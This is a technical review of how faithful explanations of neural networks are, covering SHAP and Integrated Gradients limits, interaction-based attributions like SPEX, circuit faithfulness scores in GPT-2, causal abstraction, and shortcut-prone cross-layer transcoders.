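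Bilodeau and colleagues set up the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as income rises within a distance δ of the applicant's income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the heat-map and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis over all models for which it is true. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models for which the alternative is true. A user who ignores the heat-map and tosses a fair coin gets ½ for both, and in general any such guesser has a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

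specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

So no way of reading the heat-map can guarantee better results than guessing.

A loan model that uses only income shows why. Suppose the applicant earns 50,000, the baseline income is 20,000, and the model's score at 50,000 is 0.6 and rising with income. With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the score at 50,000 minus the score at 20,000. If the score at 20,000 is 0.1, the attribution is +0.5. If it is 0.6, the attribution is 0, and if it is 0.9, the attribution is −0.3. All three models give this applicant the same score, and in all three a small rise in income would increase it. We can therefore produce any attribution we like by changing the model only at incomes far from the applicant's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model that depends only on income is a sum whose other terms are zero.

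Models with no interactions are therefore enough to prove the theorem, so a heat-map can fail to answer the applicant's question even when each feature contributes separately. The heat-map still accurately describes a difference between the applicant and the baseline.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some data outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, though one training example is enough. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to take the required shapes, as ordinary neural networks are. Because the theorem concerns the worst case over all such models, it may have little bearing on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with a very simple family of curves that the theorem does not cover, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under the conditions they set, the sign of the attribution still disagrees with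 the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's behavior with what a user would infer from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods that look only near the input, such as LIME and the plain *gradient* (the slope of the output with respect to each feature), sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image result is less worrying than it sounds because the experiments tested single pixels, and few people use a heat-map to find out what one pixel does.

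A user can still get a reliable answer in at least two cases. First, if the model is linear in the ordinary sense, with a fixed weight for each feature, a user who knows the baseline can recover every weight from the scores. The methods also largely agree in this case. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that a simple formula related Integrated Gradients to SHAP on a linear classifier, so a meaningful comparison required adding a small neural network. Second, if the question is about an infinitesimally small change, the gradient answers it for any model that has one, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients still may not.

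The third way is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, then n random trials within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, five trials are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature more than 90% of the time. For ten pixels varied together it takes about 20,000, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

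### Additive explanations of additive models

An explainer can get wrong what each part contributed, even when the contributions really are separate and the user asks for nothing more. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested this on models built as sums, where they could calculate the true contributions exactly. Some terms depended on several features at once. For these, they added up the explainer's scores for those features and compared the total with the term's true value, so the explainer did not have to divide a joint effect correctly.

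The table shows the error on real datasets, measured as the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. A distance of 0 means the relative sizes are all correct, and 1 means the two sets of contributions are unrelated. Each range covers two kinds of additive model, except the range for the digits, which covers one.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.001 | 0.18–0.71 | 0.43–0.65 |
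| COMPAS rearrest data | 0.000–0.001 | 0.06–0.78 | 0.27–0.86 |
| FICO credit data | 0.001–0.003 | 0.19–0.95 | 0.27–0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

LIME and MAPLE both fit straight-line models around the input, so they can go wrong when a feature's contribution follows a curve. SHAP was nearly exact on the tabular data, but on 2,000 artificial models it and every other explainer got worse as the number of features and the size and number of the interactions increased. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". Their results are also the best evidence that SHAP can recover separate contributions almost perfectly when the model has them.

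### How strongly words interact in language models

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes how researchers have extended many attribution methods from single words to pairs, and more recently to larger groups and unbroken spans of text. The number of combinations limits these extensions, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets. Methods that list every interaction up to a given size become impractical at about 20 words.

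Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found a way to handle about 1,000. They write the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. For "not bad", let s be +1 when a word is present and −1 when it is masked. Then

score = ½ s("not") + ½ s("not") s("bad").

The first term is a separate contribution and the second is an interaction. They are equally large, which also shows why the best additive formula explains half of the variance. A long text has an enormous number of possible terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of those involves only a few words. It masks words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy lines. Each important set of words affects the model's scores in a distinctive way, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify the set.

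For example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" each a positive score. SPEX identified the pair as a double negative.

To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues masked random sets of words 10,000 times for each text and calculated how much of the variance in the model's output each explanation could predict. A perfect explanation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. DistilBERT, a small classifier, classified the film reviews. The other tasks required a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to answer questions by combining facts from Wikipedia articles or by counting and calculating from a passage.

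| Task and length of input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 1,024 words or more | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Passages, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Wikipedia articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Wikipedia articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

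SHAP's negative scores have the same cause as its poor fit on "not bad". Shapley values only have to add up correctly for the complete text, while these tests mask about half of it. LIME is the fairer comparison, and its scores show that the effect of ignoring interactions depends heavily on the task. An additive formula captured most of the model's behaviour on short film reviews, but much less than half on short sets of Wikipedia sentences, where the answer depends on combining facts. Adding only pairwise interactions often made up most of the difference. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, a method limited to single words and pairs scored 0.90.

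An explanation method that better predicts a model's output can also suggest different changes to the prompt. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. They ended the story with a remark that pulling it might cause strain because you had not stretched. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them, while SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, which is a direct check of the SPEX explanation, though on only one prompt.

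SPEX needs to run the model tens of thousands of times for each text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a set of words had a large interaction, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one of its words were important too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains a collection of trees to predict the model's output on masked text and reads the interactions off the trees. Averaged over four tasks, its explanations were about 15–25% more faithful than the best additive fit. The trees do badly when the interactions lack this nested structure, as Butler and colleagues confirmed on artificial data. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also uses trees but calculates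 the interaction scores from them directly.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to a language model's attention heads, switching off different combinations of them and trying to predict the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers. Accounting for interactions also led to better choices of which heads to keep, so the assumption that components contribute separately is doubtful inside a network as well as at its input.

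The language models in the faithfulness comparisons had at most about 8 billion weights, and some were far smaller. We therefore can't infer from the results how strongly words interact in the leading models of 2026. Words probably interact more in those models, because they do far more multi-step work with long documents, but this is a guess.

### The case for heat-maps

A heat-map of a 100-word review contains 100 scores, which a reader can take in at a glance. The same review has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 groups of three. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than separate scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts that SPEX is more faithful than additive methods but questions whether its output suits the way people think. Kang and colleagues had compared SPEX's interactions with facts that human annotators marked as relevant,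 and the annotators had marked a flat set, without combinations. (By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules this comparison would in any case be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.)

Compactness is a weaker argument when texts are long. On film reviews of 128 words or more, SPEX needed fewer terms on average than the review had words, and still predicted the model's output better than LIME. Each of those terms may involve several words, though, so a reader still has more to work out.

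Heat-maps are also sometimes nearly right. LIME's 0.83 on short reviews may be good enough for someone looking for bugs, and anyone who can run the model on masked text can measure the fit before relying on it. Choosing a heat-map without this check is somewhat risky. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, which researchers should publish with each heat-map.

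The remaining defence is to claim only what a Shapley value measures. The statement that "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 is true as a description of an average over orders, and it misleads only if a reader takes it to mean that the word does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

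A high score supports a safer conclusion than a score of zero. If a model ignores a feature, its gradient for that feature is zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of zero. SHAP does too, provided that it fills in missing features without regard to the ones present. A clearly non-zero score on an X-ray's watermark would therefore be good evidence that the model uses the watermark somewhere between the baseline and this image, but a score of zero would not show that the model ignores the watermark.

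## The view that an explanation must match behaviour

Many of the tests in the last section check whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs. On the behavioural view, an explanation's faithfulness depends only on how well it predicts those outputs.

Anyone who can run a model can check its outputs, but researchers still disagree about what counts as its reasoning process. Most users also need to predict outputs. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may wonder whether a higher income would help. If an explanation answers every such question correctly, it is hard to name anything practical that it leaves out.

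Someone can hold this view without accepting the Model Assumption (that models with the same predictions reason in the same way). They only have to think that differences in reasoning don't matter when the predictions match.

### Agreement rates

When the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree, the behavioural measure is fidelity, which is how often the explanation agrees with the original model. A tree that matches the bank's network on 950 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity depends heavily on which applications are used. If the network refuses 95% of them, the explanation "it refuses everyone" also has a fidelity of 95%, although it is wrong about every applicant the network accepts.

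Researchers still use agreement rates to check replacement models. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how four Qwen-3 language models store facts from conversations, update them and use them in answers. For each operation, they gave 50 prompts to each model and its replacement and checked whether both had the same most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Average agreement was between 97.3% and 98.7%, or 146 to 148 matches out of 150 prompts.

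They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it detects differences in confidence that a shared first choice would hide. The averages were all below 0.003.

In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues detected no circuit for storing facts or answering from them. They argued that a poor replacement model could not be the reason, because the replacement agreed with the original on 98.7% of the prompts. This argument holds only if a replacement whose outputs match the original's also has matching circuits.

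### Prediction by people

Most explanations cannot make decisions themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's (2017) solution, *forward simulation*, in which people see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's decision. How often they are right serves as the agreement rate. Jacovi and Goldberg object to having people judge an explanation's quality, but in forward simulation people only use the explanation to make a prediction, which researchers can compare with the model's output.

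An explanation can pass this test just by revealing the model's output. Suppose a heat-map highlights nouns whenever the model classifies a review as positive and commas whenever the model classifies it as negative. A reader who notices the pattern can predict every classification, even if the model ignores commas.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a similar system to show why users' success at their own task is not evidence of faithfulness. Its heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with the system because they distrust the model when the explanation looks odd, even though every heat-map is false. Someone who holds the behavioural view can accept this criticism and require people to predict the model's answers to new questions, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does. The random highlighting would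 not help people make those predictions.

### A readable network that can replace the original

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, hoped to turn neural networks into code that people could understand, even if the code was as long as an operating system. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which describes this idea, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would have the same inputs and outputs as the network or only that it would capture the important elements.

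Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team at OpenAI, said that faithfulness "lies on a spectrum". Exactly identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round numbers, so the team wanted "effectively identical" ones. Goh's working definition of a faithful explanation was a readable network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. This definition allows researchers to round weights and remove those that don't affect accuracy. He said the team was not interested in readable approximations, so the acceptable part of the spectrum was very narrow.

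Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than effectively identical outputs. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may make their mistakes on different inputs, and so disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. In practice, Goh's definition may be stricter than it looks, because a network made by rounding and removing weights probably also keeps most of the original's steps.

### The faithfulness score of a circuit

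A circuit is only part of the network, so researchers must decide what to do with the rest before they can compare outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* that became the template for later scores. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*.

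GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of them form a circuit that finds the two names in a sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

They first measured the whole model's *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A *logit* is the raw score that a language model computes for each possible next word and converts into a probability. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which they built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

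They then switched off (*ablated*) all the heads outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". They did not set the outputs to zero because that can disrupt later components that rely on their usual values. The averages preserve the grammar of the template but carry no information about which name is repeated. Averages over the original sentences would still have indicated that some name is repeated, which helps with the task.

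With only the circuit's heads working normally, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept

3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

of the model's performance. It had some help, because Wang and colleagues left all the multi-layer perceptrons running, and the model cannot do the task if those after the first layer are all switched off.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues preferred also scored worse than a cruder one. When they switched off the three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Their preferred circuit includes these backup heads. The cruder circuit, which leaves them out, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the preferred circuit.

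Wang and colleagues explain the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit alone would score perfectly, but an explanation that mentioned only one would miss half of the mechanism. They therefore added a test of *completeness*. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares the average logit differences F that remain:

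|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This gap should be small for every K. When K was a random set of heads or a group of heads with the same function, the gap was small for their circuit and much larger for the cruder one. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a deliberate search found some where the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. On those subsets, the two circuits were about equally bad.

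### Newer scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the score that researchers commonly use now. It compares a clean prompt x₁, such as "The book on the table", with a corrupted one x₀, such as "The books on the table". A measure m gives the probability of suitable verbs for the clean prompt (here singular ones) minus the probability of unsuitable ones. The faithfulness of a circuit C to a model M is

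[m_C(x₁) − m_C(x₀)] / [m_M(x₁) − m_M(x₀)].

Connections outside the circuit keep the values they had on the corrupted prompt, so the circuit and the model start from the same point. Suppose the change of prompt moves m from −0.4 to 0.4 in the model but only from −0.4 to 0.3 in the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. A perfect score is 1, and a circuit that overshoots scores more than 1. (The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.)

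Researchers also use the logit difference for m, or replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in principle suits any task. Wu and colleagues found that the divergence sometimes became infinite because the computer had rounded a tiny probability down to zero.

### Computational and algorithmic unfaithfulness

Wu and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain what these scores measure. *Computational unfaithfulness* is how far the circuit's input-output function deviates from the model's over the task's inputs. *Algorithmic unfaithfulness* is a difference between the programs they carry out. Wu and colleagues regard the algorithmic kind as the genuine notion and the computational kind as "only a crude surrogate" for it. They measure the surrogate because nobody has a unified way to measure algorithmic unfaithfulness. Completeness comes closest to doing so, but there are too many subsets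 to check.

The justification for this view is that two algorithms can match only if their outputs match. This is right for perfect matches but less clear for partial ones. Suppose a pupil uses the school method of multiplication but always writes the last digit wrong. The explanation "this pupil uses the school method" would be wrong about every answer, even though it describes nearly all of the pupil's steps correctly.

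A circuit that matches a model's output on a single input may still compute a very different function. Similarly, a pupil who answers 4 to "2 × 2" may be multiplying the numbers or adding them. Answering 15 to "3 × 5" would rule out addition, and a hundred correct products would rule out many more procedures, but they would not show whether the pupil uses repeated addition or the school method.

Wu and colleagues tested a circuit with 31 connections in GPT-2 small and found that its unfaithfulness (the distance of its score from 1) was 0.267 for one sentence. When they allowed more connections, this rose to about 80, although a larger circuit should be closer to the whole model. They found that such extreme values usually occur when the model barely responds to the change of prompt. The score's denominator is then close to zero, so a small error produces a very large ratio.

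Scores computed over many sentences together were much steadier. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all the sentences before dividing, so that sentences with tiny effects cannot dominate the score. But errors can then cancel out. If the model's effect is 1 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 0 on one and 2 on the other, the combined score is a perfect 1. Agreement over many inputs is good evidence only if the circuit also comes close on most of them individually.

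The inputs also need to vary. Wu and colleagues found that two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, used different circuits for the same task when the sentence template changed. In one test, they applied a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model favoured the right verb forms on the second prompt by 0.12, but the circuit favoured the wrong ones by 0.22. Matching the model on a thousand sentences from one template may therefore be weak evidence that a circuit will match it on another.

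### Same outputs, different steps

The main objection to the behavioural view is that two systems can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. Georg Lange made this point in an online discussion of replacement models, in reply to the suggestion that faithfulness is simply agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Lange's example was also multiplication, where repeated addition and the school method give the same answer to every question, however unusual. Lange concluded that faithfulness is a stronger claim than agreement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that one kind of replacement model can match a toy network's behaviour while obscuring the steps the network takes.

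One reply is that a difference in method matters only if it affects behaviour. If two procedures give the same output for every input, someone using those outputs loses nothing by mistaking one procedure for the other. If they differ on any input, however unusual, the behavioural standard already counts the explanation as wrong for that input.

Matching behaviour is a fair standard for someone who only uses the model's answers, but less fair for someone who wants to change the model. An engineer who knew only the cruder of Wang and colleagues' circuits would expect the model to fail once the heads that copy the name were switched off, when in fact the backup heads would take over. A behavioural standard can cover such cases only if it also counts the outputs of altered models as behaviour.

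### Testing far from the fitted data

Those who give this reply also concede that agreement on familiar inputs is not enough. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, a substitute with a different mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers must therefore test an explanation on inputs very unlike the data they fitted it to.

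Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of small networks trained to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They reduced the numbers that determine where the network's second layer directs its attention to just four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

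Another simplification made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, which is close to how a person might describe the method. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified one did slightly better. A simplified explanation can therefore make a network seem more accurate than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

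Circuits can fail in the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines models with few non-zero weights. An automatic procedure removes components from a model until a small circuit remains. One task was to continue prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names had opposite genders in all the prompts used to find the circuit, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

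Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish between these rules. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 runs of the procedure, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the original prompts, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts. The procedure also found a circuit of about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A good score on the fitted data can therefore owe more to the search than to how the model works.

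Nobody can test every input, and a random sample of ordinary ones would probably miss the cases that matter. The same-gender prompts were a good test because they separated two possible rules. Even someone who cares only about outputs may therefore need ideas about the mechanism to decide which outputs to check. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to choose inputs. The circuit detects the repeated name, so they repeated both names, for example by adding a sentence about Mary's good day before the one in which John gives the milk away. The model then favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the model does with them.

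## The view that an explanation must match the algorithm

Wang and colleagues used their account of GPT-2's mechanism to decide which sentences to test. On the algorithmic view, an explanation must describe the mechanism correctly, even if its outputs match the network's on every input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that a network that has learned to generalise contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". It consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. (Whether a network has only one such explanation is disputed.) Their definition of explanatory faithfulness makes the idea testable. An algorithmic explanation implies certain values at each layer of the network, and it is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that these values match the network's activations on those inputs.

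Suppose a pupil multiplies 23 by 14, and we explain the answer as repeated addition. The pupil's page should then show the running totals 23, 46 and 69. If it shows the partial products 92 and 230 instead, the explanation is wrong. Researchers can check a network more closely than a teacher can check a pupil, because they can read every activation exactly, but the explanation has to be specific enough to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation that could run as a program, with stages that researchers can locate in particular layers.

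### Why matching outputs may not be enough

The main worry about an explanation with a different mechanism is that it may behave differently from the network on unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks did. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks this threatens the hope of explanations that people can trust.

Olah traces the problem to a change of tools in 2024, from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few readable units. A poor choice of units might make the network's computation hard to follow, but it would not mislead anyone about what the activation contained. A transcoder models the computation itself by predicting a layer's output from its input. It can have readable units and very small errors on ordinary data, and still compute the output differently from the layer.

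Olah also sees a limit on how far a transcoder's algorithm can diverge from the model's, because an ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to reproduce that layer's actual output. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

Sometimes people also want to know the method a network uses for its own sake. Georg Lange and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to find out whether a language model calculates the answer to a maths problem or has memorised it, which can't be determined from a correct answer alone.

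### Swapping values inside a small network

Lange and colleagues built a small network by hand, so they knew its mechanism exactly. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 when it is false, and g + h does the same for c XOR d. The second layer has a single neuron,

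i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

We can check whether the second layer uses these values with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, called the base, replace some of its internal values with those computed on another input, called the source, and let the rest of the computation continue. In the table, which lists inputs in the order a, b, c, d, only the first XOR is true for the base and only the second is true for the source.

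| | e | f | g | h | Output i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source input (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base input, with g and h from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The combination gives an output of 1, although neither input does. We would expect this if the second layer combines the results of the two XORs. If the output came directly from a, b, c and d, it would not have changed, because those inputs stayed the same.

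*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such experiments. It treats an explanation as a simple causal model, which here could have the variables P for "a XOR b", Q for "c XOR d" and R for "P AND Q". An alignment map assigns neurons to each variable, in this case e and f to P, g and h to Q, and i to R. The map also translates the neurons' values into the variables' values, so that P is true when e + f = 1.

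The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the alignment map covers,

translation of (network after the intervention) = simple model after the matching intervention.

In the example, the matching intervention makes Q true while P stays true, so R becomes true and i becomes 1, as the theory requires.

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 pairs of base and source for testing P, another 256 for testing Q, and 4,096 combinations of a base with separate sources for both. We don't need to run them all, because after any of these swaps e + f and g + h are each still 0 or 1, so i is 1 exactly when both sums are 1. The simple model is therefore an exact causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues worked through a similar case and wrote a program to verify the result. Their hand-built network judges whether two pairs of shapes are either both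 matched or both unmatched.

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, although Geiger and colleagues also define approximate versions. The simple model can omit details, but what it includes must be exactly right. For example, the alignment map translates both "e is 1 and f is 0" and "e is 0 and f is 1" as "P is true", so the simple model leaves out which of a and b was true.

The theory also does not settle how many steps an explanation should have. Geiger and colleagues treat behavioural tests as the case in which the simple model has only an input and an output. They also take bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and merge its steps until only the sorted list is left. Someone who holds the algorithmic view must therefore add that an explanation has to include intermediate steps, and specify which alignment maps are acceptable.

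### A transcoder that skips a step

Lange and colleagues next trained a *cross-layer transcoder* on the XOR network. Each unit in a per-layer transcoder reads one layer's input and helps predict only that layer's output. The units of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. Anthropic's researchers had introduced this design because similar units often appear in consecutive layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive.

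The cross-layer transcoder had 32 units per layer and was trained on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure toward sparsity in training, no second-layer unit was ever active. Eight first-layer units produced all the outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the values of e, f, g, h and i directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding values to zero.

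Suppose we swap g and h in this transcoder, with the same base and source as before. The transcoder computes i from first-layer units that read only a, b, c and d, so i stays at 0, whereas in the original network it changes to 1. (This assumes that the swap does not activate any of the unused second-layer units.) The transcoder would give the wrong output for 64 of the 256 pairs that test Q, namely those in which a XOR b is true for the base and c XOR d differs between the base and the source.

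For their own check, the researchers cut the connection between the two layers of the original network, and the network stopped working. They also trained a per-layer transcoder, whose second-layer units read only e, f, g and h. After the swap in the table, those four values are the same as for the ordinary input (1, −1, 1, −1), where the correct output is 1. This transcoder would therefore pass the test that the cross-layer one fails.

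The example exposes a weakness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. The cross-layer transcoder gives the right values at both layers for all 16 inputs, so it would be perfectly faithful if we read layer-by-layer agreement literally. Later in their paper, they add a stronger condition that would exclude the lookup table: the explanation must match the model's causal structure at each stage. We need an intervention to find out which values produced which, because matching activations only show that the right values are present.

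### Why training favours the shortcut

Training rewards a transcoder for accurate predictions and for having few active units. In the XOR example, some first-layer units have to be active anyway to reproduce e, f, g and h. If they also write i, the number of active units stays the same, while using a separate second-layer unit to write i would increase it.

Some training methods also penalise the size of a unit's outgoing weights, but this only weakens the incentive to use one unit for several layers instead of separate units. The penalty depends on the length of all the unit's outgoing weights taken together as one vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, if a unit writes to N layers with weights of length 1 for each, the combined length is √N. The weights of a unit that writes to nine layers therefore have a length of 3, while the weights of nine separate units have lengths that add up to 9. The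 calculation is the same whether the original network computes its answer in one step or several.

A shortcut can also become impractically large. With 20 XORs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 41 neurons, but a lookup table with one unit for each input that makes the expression true would need more than a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for harder problems, which could force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

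An explanation can also sometimes be right to skip layers. Several layers may act like one large layer, each adding to the same result, and can then be fairly summarised as a single unit. Lange and colleagues propose testing for this by cutting the interaction between the layers. If the behaviour survives, the layers were contributing in parallel, and if it breaks, they were carrying out separate steps.

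Anthropic's researchers had already noticed a possible failure of this kind in their own work. They gave a language model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. In per-layer transcoders, units for Copenhagen activated a unit for Denmark, and the city and country units then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this back-and-forth. The researchers accepted that if the original model does work this way, their cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful in this respect.

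### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model well enough to repeat the XOR experiment on one, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same problem. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

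They then used existing transcoders to trace how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, produced its top prediction on 60 prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily through the model.

The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT licence, a widely copied software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, one group of units promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs. The second group was not specific to the licence, since it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed these units in the opposite direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and they got similar results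 with a licence they had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb units. Its circuit led mostly from units for individual words straight to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text.

Lange and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as indirect. Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is right and the per-layer ones show an intermediate step that does not occur. The steering experiment makes this less likely, because the verb units affect the model's output on other texts, but it does not show that Gemma relies on them for the licence.

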